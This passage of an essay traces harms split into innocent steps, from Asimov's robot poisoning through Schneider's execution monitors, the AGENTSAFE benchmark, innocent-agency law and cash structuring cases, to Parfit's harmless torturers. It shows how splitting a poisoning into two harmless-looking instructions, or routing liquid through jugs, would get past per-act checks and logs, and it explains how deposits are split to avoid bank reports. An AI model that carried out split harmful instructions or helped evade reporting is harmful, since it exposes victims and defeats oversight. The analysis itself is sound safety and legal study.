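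To prevent the harm, only one robot within reach of the glass would need to know that the milk had been altered and that somebody was about to drink it. This is far less than common knowledge, the strongest form of group knowledge that Halpern and Moses describe, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that a group cannot reach common knowledge when messages may fail to arrive. If every robot on Solaria reported one act a minute to every other robot, the network would have to carry about 40,000 trillion messages a minute. A log in each kitchen of what robots had added to food and drink would be enough, and it would need only a few entries a day.

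Even a tag tied to the glass might be enough, since it would stay with the glass. But a log or a tag is useless if the serving robot does not check it. In the invented figures, robots would have to check 10,000 glasses to find the five altered ones, so a robot that skipped the check to save time would almost never notice a difference.

The robots could check more selectively if the log also recorded what people told them. The man said the milk would be thrown away, and now a robot is taking it to the table, so either he lied or the plan has changed. Suppose three of the four cooks had said they were flavoring a drink, while the fourth was experimenting and liked the result. A robot that stopped only the glasses being used differently from what people had said would prevent the murder and block one innocent drink.

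The murderer could avoid the contradiction by admitting that somebody would drink the milk, but the first robot would then ask what was in the bottle. The three honest cooks would also have to answer that question, and they could tell the truth.

### Monitors that keep track of a program's history

Programmers face a version of this problem when they run software they do not trust. A program may legitimately need to read files and send messages, but if it reads a private file and then sends a message, it may be leaking the file's contents. A rule that judges one act at a time could prevent such leaks only by banning all reading or all sending.

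In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program before it sends a message.

The same design works for milk, with one small memory for each glass:

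| State of the glass | A robot wants to add a liquid | A robot wants to serve it | A robot wants to throw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Allow, and mark the glass as altered | Allow | Allow |
| Altered | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Schneider also proved that these monitors can enforce only policies that are safety properties. Roughly, this means that every violation happens at a definite point in a run and nothing the program does later can undo it. Whether a run breaks the policy must also depend on that run alone. Basin (2012), summarizing the result, notes that policies that control access according to what a program did earlier meet these conditions. The rule about altered milk also meets them.

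Calvin's falling weight is harder for such a monitor. Dropping the weight and then catching it does no harm, but Schneider's monitors cannot use information about future steps. Because the program might stop at any moment, they have to block any step that would be unacceptable if nothing came after it. A monitor protecting the man would therefore have to forbid every drop, even when the robot would have caught the weight.

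The monitor could not let the drop happen and step in later, because it can only stop the robot, and the weight would keep falling. Schneider similarly argues that a monitor cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone waits for a resource, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. The First Law's inaction clause does better here because it makes the robot catch the weight. By contrast, in another of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

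For the milk, the trouble is more likely to come from Schneider's condition that the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor's memory. A Solarian robot's own memory fails this condition because the robot will erase it if a human tells it to. The kitchen log would also fail if a robot could delete entries on request. The more foolproof robots that Leebig promises would need a record that no ordinary order could change.

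The monitor must also recognize every way of doing what it is supposed to prevent. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others buried deep in the system, and that the policy has to cover them all. A poisoner who knew about the log could have one robot put the liquid into a jug and another fill the glass from the jug an hour later. The log would show nothing added to the glass. He could also freeze the liquid into ice cubes. A reliable record would have to follow the liquid from one container to the next, which is much more work than marking a glass.

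The monitor's location also matters. Schneider suggests that each computer in a network can enforce its own part of a policy, which uses fewer resources and means that fewer machines have to be trusted. This works when everything a rule covers happens on one machine. If each robot had its own monitor, one monitor would record the liquid being added and another would record the milk being served. Each would allow the step it recorded, so the log has to cover at least the whole kitchen.

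It follows from Schneider's analysis that a monitor that enforces a safety property will still enforce it if it forbids more, so a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property. By that standard, refusing every order to add a liquid is as good as refusing to serve altered milk, since both prevent the murder. To judge which safeguard is better, we also have to count needless refusals, of which the first rule causes 999 and the second causes four.

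### Would the poisoned drink pass a modern test?

*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models that control a robot in simulated kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms. Its categories of harm are loosely based on Asimov's Three Laws. For example, damage to furniture comes under the Second Law, which in Asimov is about obedience. The test gives a model hazardous instructions and checks whether it refuses them, makes a plan or carries the plan out.

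They define an instruction as unsafe if the plan it leads to contains at least one action likely to do unacceptable harm to a person, an object or the robot itself. One of their examples is "poison the person's drink", which would count as unsafe under any sensible estimate of harm.

Baley's murderer would instead split the job into two instructions. Someone estimating the harm of each would mark the second as unsafe if they knew about the poison, because serving poisoned milk is likely to kill the guest. If they knew only what each robot knew, they would pass both. Taking milk to a guest would look as innocent as "put the apple into the fridge", one of the instructions Liu and colleagues list as harmless.

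The definition can therefore label the case correctly after the fact, but a robot could not use it to protect the guest. The robot would apply it to one instruction at a time and look for a single harmful action within each plan.

A rule that judges one act at a time also resembles the modified First Law at Hyper Base, because it prohibits harmful actions but has no clause about inaction. Suppose somebody tells a robot to drop a weight over a man and catch it before it hits him. If the robot will reliably catch it, the plan may contain no action likely to hurt him. But if the robot drops the weight and then stands still, the man is hurt because the robot left out part of a safe plan.

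Liu and colleagues also tested instructions disguised with six techniques, which include translating them into other languages, putting them into cipher and adding persuasive arguments. Each disguised version has to stay close in meaning to the original. Splitting an instruction does not meet this requirement, since neither half of Baley's plot means "poison the person's drink".

It is reasonable to test first whether the models refuse an open request, because nobody needs to trick a robot that will poison a drink when asked. Divided instructions are also much harder to test thoroughly. A set of 1,000 harmless instructions contains 999,000 ordered pairs, and almost all of them are harmless too.

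A tester would probably have to write the dangerous pairs by hand and then judge each pair as a whole. The test would also need many harmless pairs that look similar, such as the cook's flavored milk. Without them, a robot that refused the second instruction in every pair would get a perfect score.

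## Unknowing hands and split payments: two answers from the law

Nearly four centuries before *The Naked Sun*, English judges ruled on a case in which someone unknowingly delivered another person's poison. In *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), a man who wanted to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple. She gave it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The judges held the father guilty of murdering the girl, although he had not meant her to have the apple. They held the mother innocent because she did not know about the poison.

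Lawyers now call this principle innocent agency. If a person commits a crime through an unwitting instrument, the law treats the instrument's act as that person's own.

Edmund Plowden, who reported the 1573 case, adds that Saunders saw his wife hand over the apple. Saunders remarked that apples were bad for small children, but let the girl eat it so that nobody would suspect him. He was in much the same position as Calvin's robot while the weight is falling, because he could have prevented the death and chose not to.

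The judges also said that a man who orders a killing and clearly calls it off before it happens is not an accessory. Calling it off is simple with a hired killer, who knows the plan, but someone who works through an unwitting instrument has to stop the act itself. Saunders would have had to take the apple away, and the man in Baley's example would have to tell a robot not to serve the milk.

### A bottle on the mantelpiece

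In *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby son George, who was in the care of a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her to give him some every night as medicine. The nurse thought he didn't need any medicine, according to LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a summary of the Michael case that carries another case's name. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, the nurse left the bottle on the mantelpiece, and another child found it and gave some to George, who died.

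Michael argued that the other child had caused the death, but the judges held that she had caused it herself. The ruling goes further than the apple case, because Saunders handed the apple to the person who passed it on. Michael had never asked the child to do anything, and the nurse she did ask had not obeyed.

Michael's argument has some merit, since she had not planned what happened and could not have predicted it. But she had put poison, under a false description, within reach of the people around George so that one of them would give it to him, and she was mistaken only about which one would.

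The result might have been different if the nurse had recognized the laudanum and given it to George on purpose. The nurse would then have been a murderer, and Michael would not have been acting through an innocent person. Prosecutors would have had to charge Michael as a party to the nurse's crime. Innocent agency depends on what the person taking the last step knows, as Baley's version of the First Law does.

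Modern criminal codes state the principle in general terms. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, makes people answerable for crimes they commit through others. *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, a chapter of a legal treatise, says that the section adopts an already accepted principle. A 1972 version in the Hawaii Revised Statutes applies when the defendant has the state of mind that the crime requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act. The Marshall Islands has nearly the same rule, also numbered 2.06, in *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity*.

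"Irresponsible" extends the rule to people who have some idea of what they are doing but whom the law does not hold fully responsible, such as young children. The extended rule would probably cover Bik. Gladia fits less well because she was an adult who knew she was striking her husband. A court might find both her and Leebig guilty.

A court would therefore agree with Leebig that the man who gave the order is the murderer. It might not even need the rule of innocent agency, because a robot is not legally a person and prosecutors could treat it like a trap. Using a second robot would not change the result. Under innocent agency, each robot's act counts as the man's, so he both added the poison and served the milk.

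But it does so only after the death. The threat of a murder conviction may discourage some people from giving such orders, but it is less likely to stop someone who chose the method because it is hard to trace.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport and rubbed poison on his face. He died on the way to a hospital. Within days, Malaysian police arrested Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show.

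The women said that men posing as producers had paid them to play similar tricks on strangers in public places, and that nobody had been harmed. If that is true, the men had a better way of keeping them ignorant than the man in Baley's example, who offers the robot only his word, because the women had seen for themselves that the tricks were harmless.

Prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing, citing security footage of the two hurrying to the washrooms afterwards. The defense replied that people naturally wash their hands after smearing something on a stranger's face. Huong had also gone back to the airport two days later, though a murderer would have had good reason to stay away, and police arrested her there.

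In August 2018 the trial judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough to require a defence from both women. Neither ever testified. In March 2019, after the Indonesian government had lobbied for Siti Aisyah, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against her without giving a reason in court. The judge discharged her without acquitting her, so prosecutors could in principle charge her again.

Vietnam asked for the same treatment for Huong, and the prosecutors refused. In April 2019 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months, counted from her arrest. With time off, she went home the following month.

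So no court decided whether the women had believed in the prank. Huong's plea is poor evidence of what she knew, because a murder conviction would have meant a mandatory death sentence and the plea got her home within weeks. That the two cases ended differently is also poor evidence, since the women told much the same story.

Who planned the killing is also still disputed. Police named four North Korean men as suspects, but they had left Malaysia on the day Kim died and have never stood trial. South Korea and the United States hold the North Korean government responsible, which denies any involvement.

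If the women told the truth, the doctrine of innocent agency makes the men who recruited them the murderers. But a court can apply that doctrine only to people who are brought before it. Whoever plans such a killing need not be near the victim, while the people who unknowingly carry it out appear on security footage and have no reason to run.

By the women's account, the plot also depended far more on deceit than on dividing up the task. If they had compared notes beforehand, each would have learned only that someone else believed the same story about a television show.

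### When a bank is the instrument

Cash can also pass through unknowing hands. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must send the government a report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Investigators use the reports to look for money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. A customer who wants to avoid a report can split a large sum into smaller ones. The bank then files no report and does nothing wrong, because it knows of no transaction large enough to require one.

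The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes an early attempt to punish someone for splitting payments. Prosecutors accused a man named Tobon-Builes of concealing about $185,200 by buying some twenty-one cashier's checks, which a bank draws on its own funds. Each was for less than $10,000, and he bought them under various names. He correctly replied that he had no duty to report anything, but an appeals court rejected that defense in 1983.

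In 1986 Congress banned the splitting itself, which lawyers call structuring. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 in the U.S. Code, applies only to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the report. They may not cause a bank to fail to file it, and they may not structure a transaction or help anyone else do so. The first prohibition resembles innocent agency because it makes the customer responsible for the bank's innocent omission.

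The ban on structuring goes further because it does not require anyone to be harmed, whereas Catherine Michael was not guilty of murder until George died. The money can be honestly earned, and the crime is complete once the customer splits it to avoid the report. Investigators can therefore act on a series of payments before they know what the money is for. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or ten if they are also breaking another law or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

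### Three deposits of $9,000

Suppose a customer has $27,000 in cash. Whether a bank reports it and whether the customer commits a crime are separate questions.

| How the money reaches the bank | Must a bank report it? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit of $27,000 | Yes | No |
| Three deposits of $9,000 on Monday, at three branches of one bank | Yes, because they come to $27,000 in a day | Yes, if the customer meant to avoid the report |
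| Three deposits of $9,000 at one bank, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No | Yes, if the customer meant to avoid the report |
| Three deposits of $9,000 on Monday, at three different banks | No | Yes, if the customer meant to avoid the report |
| Three deposits of $9,000 on three days, because a shop takes that much each day | No | No |

The second row depends on a rule that requires each bank to add up a customer's cash transactions for the day. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax service, explains the rule in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Officials call a same-day split "imperfect structuring" because the bank still files its report, usually without the customer knowing.

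The adding-up rule combines a customer's payments only within one business day. A customer who pays in $9,000 on each of 250 business days can therefore move $2.25 million a year without a report under this rule. A longer period would reduce that amount, but however long it was, he could still avoid reports by spreading out his payments. If banks added up seven days, for example, he could pay in $9,000 a week, or $468,000 a year. The seven-day rule would also catch a café that banks $2,000 a day, six days a week, and cause about fifty reports a year on that café alone.

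The structuring ban has no such time limit. It covers deposits on different days and at different banks if the customer split the money to avoid a report. Banks must also report activity that looks suspicious, so a teller who notices a series of $9,000 deposits can alert the government even though no day's total exceeds $10,000.

All of this assumes someone can tell that the deposits belong together. The law requires a bank to identify anyone who buys cashier's checks with $3,000 or more in cash, counting purchases made at about the same time as one. The bank keeps the record and gives it to the Treasury on request. If a customer buys a $9,000 check at each of three banks, no single bank can see all three purchases, and the Treasury must request the records to connect them.

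A false name hides the link between the purchases, as Tobon-Builes seems to have understood. A customer can also send friends to make the purchases. If the friends know nothing about the report, they are unwitting instruments, and the bank's records will identify them as the buyers.

The deposits in the third and fifth rows of the table look identical, so no one could tell them apart even with complete records. The law distinguishes them by the customer's purpose, which no bank can record.

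### What Ratzlaf had to know

Waldemar Ratzlaf's purpose was unusually clear. In October 1988 he owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack, and he arrived with a shopping bag full of cash. The staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. They lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks.

Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt, which makes eight checks. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one each. When the bank said that it would have to report the pair, they canceled the purchase. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more checks for him. (The law requiring identification for such purchases dates from that November, too late for his first round.)

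He admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew the splitting was illegal. At the time, the criminal penalty applied to people "willfully violating" the ban, and the two sides disagreed about whether "willfully" required that knowledge. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, the appeals courts had agreed with the government's reading until one of them rejected it in 1993.

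The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Ratzlaf. Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion held that the ban already applied only to people who meant to evade the report, so "willfully" had to require something more. She also denied that splitting cash is so obviously wrong that anyone who does it must know it is a crime. In one of her examples, a small business owner takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. Others might split deposits for fear that the bank's reports will attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

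People also split payments legally to stay under other limits. The United States once charged a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, and the Supreme Court said in 1873 that a man who owed $20 could write two $10 checks and pay no duty. Ginsburg's modern example was a taxpayer who gives somebody $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, so that each gift falls within a separate year's allowance.

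Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought that a person who knew about the reports and set out to evade them acted willfully. He argued that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government monitors large cash payments, and so cannot claim to be surprised by the law. He also thought that splitting tens of thousands of dollars to keep information from the government was hardly innocent.

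Blackmun has the better argument about Ratzlaf himself. A man who cancels a purchase when he hears the word "report" knows what he is doing. But the government conceded in court that its reading would also expose the woman who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week to prosecution. The majority was more worried about people like her, and expected that juries could still infer from a defendant's conduct that he knew the law.

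Congress settled the matter in September 1994, eight months after the decision, by giving the structuring ban its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". (TIGTA says that Congress removed the word from the ban itself, but the word had been in a separate section on penalties.) The government must now prove that a person split the money, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and meant to evade the report, but not that the person knew structuring was a crime.

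### What the seizures caught

The government can also take the money without convicting anyone. In a civil forfeiture, it brings a case against the property and only has to show that a violation was more likely than not. It can seize the money before proving this, once a judge finds probable cause to believe that someone structured it.

TIGTA examined 301 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the tax service's criminal branch had seized assets mainly for structuring. The auditors could establish where the money came from in 278 of them. They found evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26 of those, or 9 percent. The other 252 involved apparently legal money, most of it from businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. The tax service established tax violations in only 21 of these 252 cases. The government kept $17.1 million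 from the remaining 231, an average of about $74,000 per case.

The investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA obtained usable warrant papers or similar documents for 235 investigations, and 209 of these listed transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also included transactions above $10,000, which is unusual for someone trying to avoid a report. In 87 cases the bank had already filed reports on same-day transactions, so the government had some of the information that the customers were suspected of hiding.

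Investigators could not tell from the pattern what a customer knew or intended, and they usually asked only after seizing the money. TIGTA reviewed records of 229 interviews, 210 of which took place after the seizure. The judges who approved the warrants therefore seldom heard the customer's side.

In 54 cases, the owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as needing cash to buy stock or having an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry or keep. For 43 of these, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation. In another 30 cases, people said, for example, that a friend or a bank employee had advised them to stay under $10,000, or that they wanted to avoid the trouble of filling in forms.

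Someone who keeps deposits small to comply with an insurance policy is not structuring, but someone who does it to avoid a tedious form probably is, because the law forbids exactly that. TIGTA nevertheless treats both as explanations that investigators should have considered.

Many of the people in the review were therefore innocent in one sense but not in another. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew about the form and admitted keeping transactions below the limit on purpose. That comes close to a confession, even if the money was honestly earned. In the other 88, at least one of those elements was missing, and the government relied more on the pattern of transactions.

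The 9 percent figure also needs care, because TIGTA looked only at civil seizures in which structuring was the main ground. Investigators who caught a drug dealer splitting deposits might have brought a different kind of case, which would not appear in the sample. The lack of evidence against the other money also does not prove that it came from legal sources. Investigators had little reason to keep looking once they could seize money for the splitting alone, and the tax service audited very few of the people whose money it took. In 39 of the interviews, owners admitted that they wanted to hide their transactions from the government.

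Still, the program was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of these cases did nothing to advance that goal. The owners rarely fought back. Only one of the 252 cases reached a judge's decision, and the owner won because the government missed a filing deadline. Settling was often cheaper than suing, and some owners may have feared criminal charges if they resisted. The agencies also had a financial interest in the outcome, because local police and other partners could receive up to 80 percent of what the government kept.

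Richard Weber, who led the criminal branch, replied that it had never broken the structuring laws. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reported his response, in which he pointed out that those laws do not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was right about that, but the point defends his investigators better than it defends the law.

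### Repairs to the law, and where to draw the line

In October 2014, before TIGTA finished its review, the tax service said it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in 2015. The tax service later sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Justice (2018) said it was still following those priorities and defended the reports as useful to investigators.

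An agency can reverse its own policy, so some members of Congress wanted a statute. Money Laundering News (2017) described a bill, the RESPECT Act, that would limit the tax service's power to seize money for structuring without an underlying crime. Congress enacted the bill's main provisions in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The tax service may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing.

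The 2019 limit protects the restaurant owner's savings, but it applies only to seizures by the tax service. Prosecutors can still charge someone with structuring even if the money was earned legally. The limit also makes the ban less useful to investigators, who now need evidence of some other wrongdoing before they can take the money.

The reports burden honest customers very little, but banks file many of them. In a letter summarized by Orrick (2026), two members of Congress put the number at about 21.5 million for 2025. They also cited government auditors' finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports. A report that goes unread this year may still be useful later, when an investigator looks up a name.

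Raising the limit would reduce the number of reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) described a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000. The three deposits of $9,000 would then trigger no report even if the customer made them all on one day, because they total only $27,000. As of September 2026, the limit was still $10,000. The Treasury Secretary told Congress that month that he was working on an increase that would account for how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

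The Treasury has lowered the reporting limit along part of the Mexican border, where it suspects drug cartels of moving cash. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) explains that currency exchanges, check cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027. A customer who changed $9,000 there on each of three days would trigger three reports. To change the same $27,000 without triggering any, he would need at least 28 transactions, each below $1,000. The Treasury expects some customers to split transactions to stay under the new limit, and it has encouraged the businesses to report anyone who appears to be doing so.

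## The harmless torturers: wrongs made of acts that each do no harm

A customer who splits $27,000 into three deposits relies on each one being too small to report. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined bandits who divide a theft in a similar way. A hundred of them raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. In the first raid, every bandit eats one villager's plateful. A week later, every bandit takes one bean from each plate, which again empties all the plates. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the passage, in which Glover says that nobody can detect the pleasure of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

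The plates hold 10,000 beans between them. In both raids the bandits eat all of them, a hundred each, and the whole village goes hungry. (Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's article, puts the total at 1,000, which would leave only ten for each bandit.)

Glover answers the bandit case with what he calls the principle of divisibility. When a harm builds up in amounts too small to notice, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Each bandit has taken a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, which makes one lunch. According to Pomona College, Glover treats elections differently because they have a sharp boundary. Once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing, and Glover thinks an act that really makes no difference is not wrong.

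### A thousand switches

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adapted the bean story to pain, which gives the culprits a better excuse. A bean is missing whether or not anyone notices, but it is less clear that a pain can get worse if the person in pain cannot tell.

In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. The victims start the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times, and the victim ends up in severe pain, although no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button once, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every torturer still causes a thousand turns, but they are now spread across all the victims. Each victim's switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer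 makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Philosophers call the torturers' excuse the inefficacy argument. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes it roughly as the claim that if an act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from the act.

Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days. He argues that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people". He rejects the rule that, when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. He tests this rule on two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman makes the man worse off, given what the other does, so the rule has the absurd implication that neither has done anything wrong.

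A rule that applies to one act at a time could still stop the torturers by forbidding anyone to press the button. It would also forbid some harmless presses, such as one by a torturer who comes in alone on a day when the victims feel fine, but that would be no loss. Parfit's example of commuters is harder for such a rule to handle. A driver who takes his car at rush hour saves himself some time and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in all. The same trip on an empty road delays nobody. A rule based only on the trip, and not on the traffic, has to either allow the traffic jam or ban driving on empty roads.

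### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

Parfit thinks pain can get worse without the victim noticing, because a person might want it to stop very slightly more without being able to detect the change. If pain could not get worse unnoticed, no single turn of the switch would make the victim's pain worse, yet after a thousand turns he is in agony. Anyone who disagrees with Parfit therefore has to say that a thousand steps, none of which makes the pain worse, can together make it much worse.

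If Parfit is right about this, we can condemn each torturer without mentioning the others. Each adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total is as great as the pain he used to inflict on one. Parfit still preferred in 1984 to appeal to what the torturers do together, partly because of a case he calls the Single Torturer, in which only one torturer turns up one morning. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns would have produced, and he presses his button. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who did not. If they are right, the amount of pain each torturer adds cannot make the thousand guilty, since the Single Torturer adds the same amount.

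Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough and unfinished draft, he says that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He replaces the lone torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who is visiting on holiday. The uncle tells him that lightning has left the machines half-primed, and offers him a turn. Parfit asks how it could matter to the victims, or to what the nephew ought to do, whether lightning or the uncle's colleagues supplied the first half of the current.

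He also thought the appeal to groups depends on the simpler explanation. To decide who belongs to the group that hurts the victims, we have to know whose acts affect them, even slightly. Someone who pours water into a tank that is already full does the same thing as the people who filled it, but adds nothing.

The draft does more to weaken Parfit's 1984 principle than to excuse the torturers, whom he still condemns. But his new explanation requires that pain can get worse without anyone noticing, and many people find that harder to accept than the idea that people can be guilty because they belong to a group.

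### Kagan's switches and Nefsky's heap

Shelly Kagan wanted to condemn each torturer individually without relying on unnoticed pain. He was defending consequentialism, the view that the results of acts make them right or wrong. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) starts with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect on the farm, and one causes it to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who has no idea how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is an expected harm of one chicken's death. The same reasoning works whenever some act in a series triggers the harm. If a thousand people take part, each causes an expected harm of a thousandth of the total, even though most of them will turn out to have caused none.

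Kagan argues that the torture case must contain a trigger, even though none is apparent. He imagines a machine with a thousand switches and asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. The victim says no with every switch off and yes with every switch on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never change, so at least one switch must make a difference that he can feel.

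Kagan thinks the first difference in the victim's response might be a moment's hesitation rather than a sudden scream. The victim might also be unable to tell setting 66 from setting 67 when he compares them directly, yet notice that 67 feels different from no current and 66 does not.

In an invented example, each victim goes from mild pain to agony in 50 steps that he can feel. The steps fall at unknown points among the thousand turns, and these points differ between victims. One more turn then has a 1 in 20 chance of being a felt step for any given victim, so about 50 of the thousand victims would feel it. Each of those 50 would move a fiftieth of the way to agony, so their added pain would equal one person's full torture. Kagan's argument is strongest here because it reaches the same total as Parfit's without relying on unnoticed pain.

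Kagan's argument works less well if the torturer knows more. If he is sure that his 999 colleagues will press their buttons, his own press matters only if a victim can tell 999 turns from a thousand. If he has tested all the machines and knows that none of the victims can, his expected harm is zero. His colleagues can all say the same, since each of them also makes the difference between 999 turns and a thousand. The increases in pain that victims can feel come at lower numbers of turns, and no one person could have prevented them. Kagan's argument shows that some number of turns must make a difference, but that need not be the number the torturers actually reach.

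In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) attacks the argument about expected harm in general. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so a shopper may have good reason to think the next big order is far off. The expected harm of buying a chicken could then be much less than the harm to one chicken.

Julia Nefsky disputes Kagan's claim that there has to be a trigger. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) explains that her reply, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), draws on an ancient puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking all of them does. If somebody removes the grains one by one and asks us each time whether a heap remains, we will change our answer at some point. That doesn't prove that the grain just removed made the difference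 between a heap and no heap. Similarly, the victim's change of answer at setting 67 may show only that he had to change it somewhere.

This is a good objection to Kagan's proof, because people's reports are unreliable near a vague boundary. If a victim reported pain in 40 of 100 trials at setting 66 and in 41 of 100 at setting 67, Kagan could attribute the extra report to a difference in how the settings feel, while a skeptic could attribute it to noise.

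Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but does not show that its conclusion is false. The comparison with heaps also raises a problem. "Heap" is a loose word, so nobody minds if there is no fact about when a pile stops being one. It is stranger to say that there is no fact about when a victim's pain increases, but Vance (2025) argues for this, and also that no single torturer causes any harm. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that there may also be no fact about whether one contribution plays any causal role.

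If they are right, Kagan's calculation does not apply, because it assumes that each torturer has some chance of triggering the harm. We would then have to condemn the torturers on other grounds. Parfit's 1984 principle is an obvious candidate, even though he later gave it up.

### What happens if one of them refuses

The two robots that poison a glass of milk between them differ from the thousand torturers, despite the apparent resemblance, because the poisoning requires both robots. Leaving out one torturer would make no perceptible difference to the victim's pain.

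| Who takes part | What happens if one of them refuses | What the others know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bandits | Each villager keeps one bean | The whole plan |
| 1,000 torturers | Each machine makes 999 turns | The whole plan |
| Two gunmen | The man still dies | Perhaps nothing about the refusal |
| Two robots | Nobody drinks poison | Only their own task |

The harm done by the bandits and the torturers builds up with each act, whereas the robots cause harm only if every step is carried out. Glover's way of dividing harm into fractions works for the beans, because each bean taken leaves a villager with one fewer. Applied to the milk, it would make each robot responsible for half a death, even though stopping either robot would save a life.

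Parfit has a rescue case with the same structure as the milk. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers all take part, and one of the four could go elsewhere and save fifty others by himself. If he counts only his quarter of the joint rescue, he will count it as saving 25 people and leave to save the fifty, and the hundred will die. Parfit concludes that each of the four should count as saving all hundred, with the others' help.

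By the same reasoning, each robot causes the whole death. Parfit says that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it, and the man with the milk would have been better off if either robot had done nothing. Each robot's innocent step does great harm given the other robot's step, so we don't need a principle about sets of acts to explain what went wrong. A rule based only on the effects of serving the milk would forbid serving it, if the robot knew those effects.

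Dividing a murder into smaller steps may make each one look more innocent, but it also gives the plot more chances to fail. If each robot had a 1 in 10 chance of refusing, independently of the others, two robots would both obey 81 percent of the time. If the murderer needed twenty robots, all of them would obey only about 12 percent of the time.

Dividing the work makes the torturers' result more certain. If one in ten of them had refused in the Bad Old Days, about a hundred victims would have been spared completely. Under the new method, a hundred refusals would still leave every machine with about 900 turns, and all thousand victims would be in terrible pain.

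### Acting without seeing the set

Parfit's principle for the torturers requires each of them to know that the group will cause suffering if enough of its members act, and to believe that enough of them will. Unlike the torturers, the robots do not meet this condition. The principle therefore does not make it wrong for a robot to serve a glass of milk it has no reason to doubt, and it does not help the robot avoid the death.

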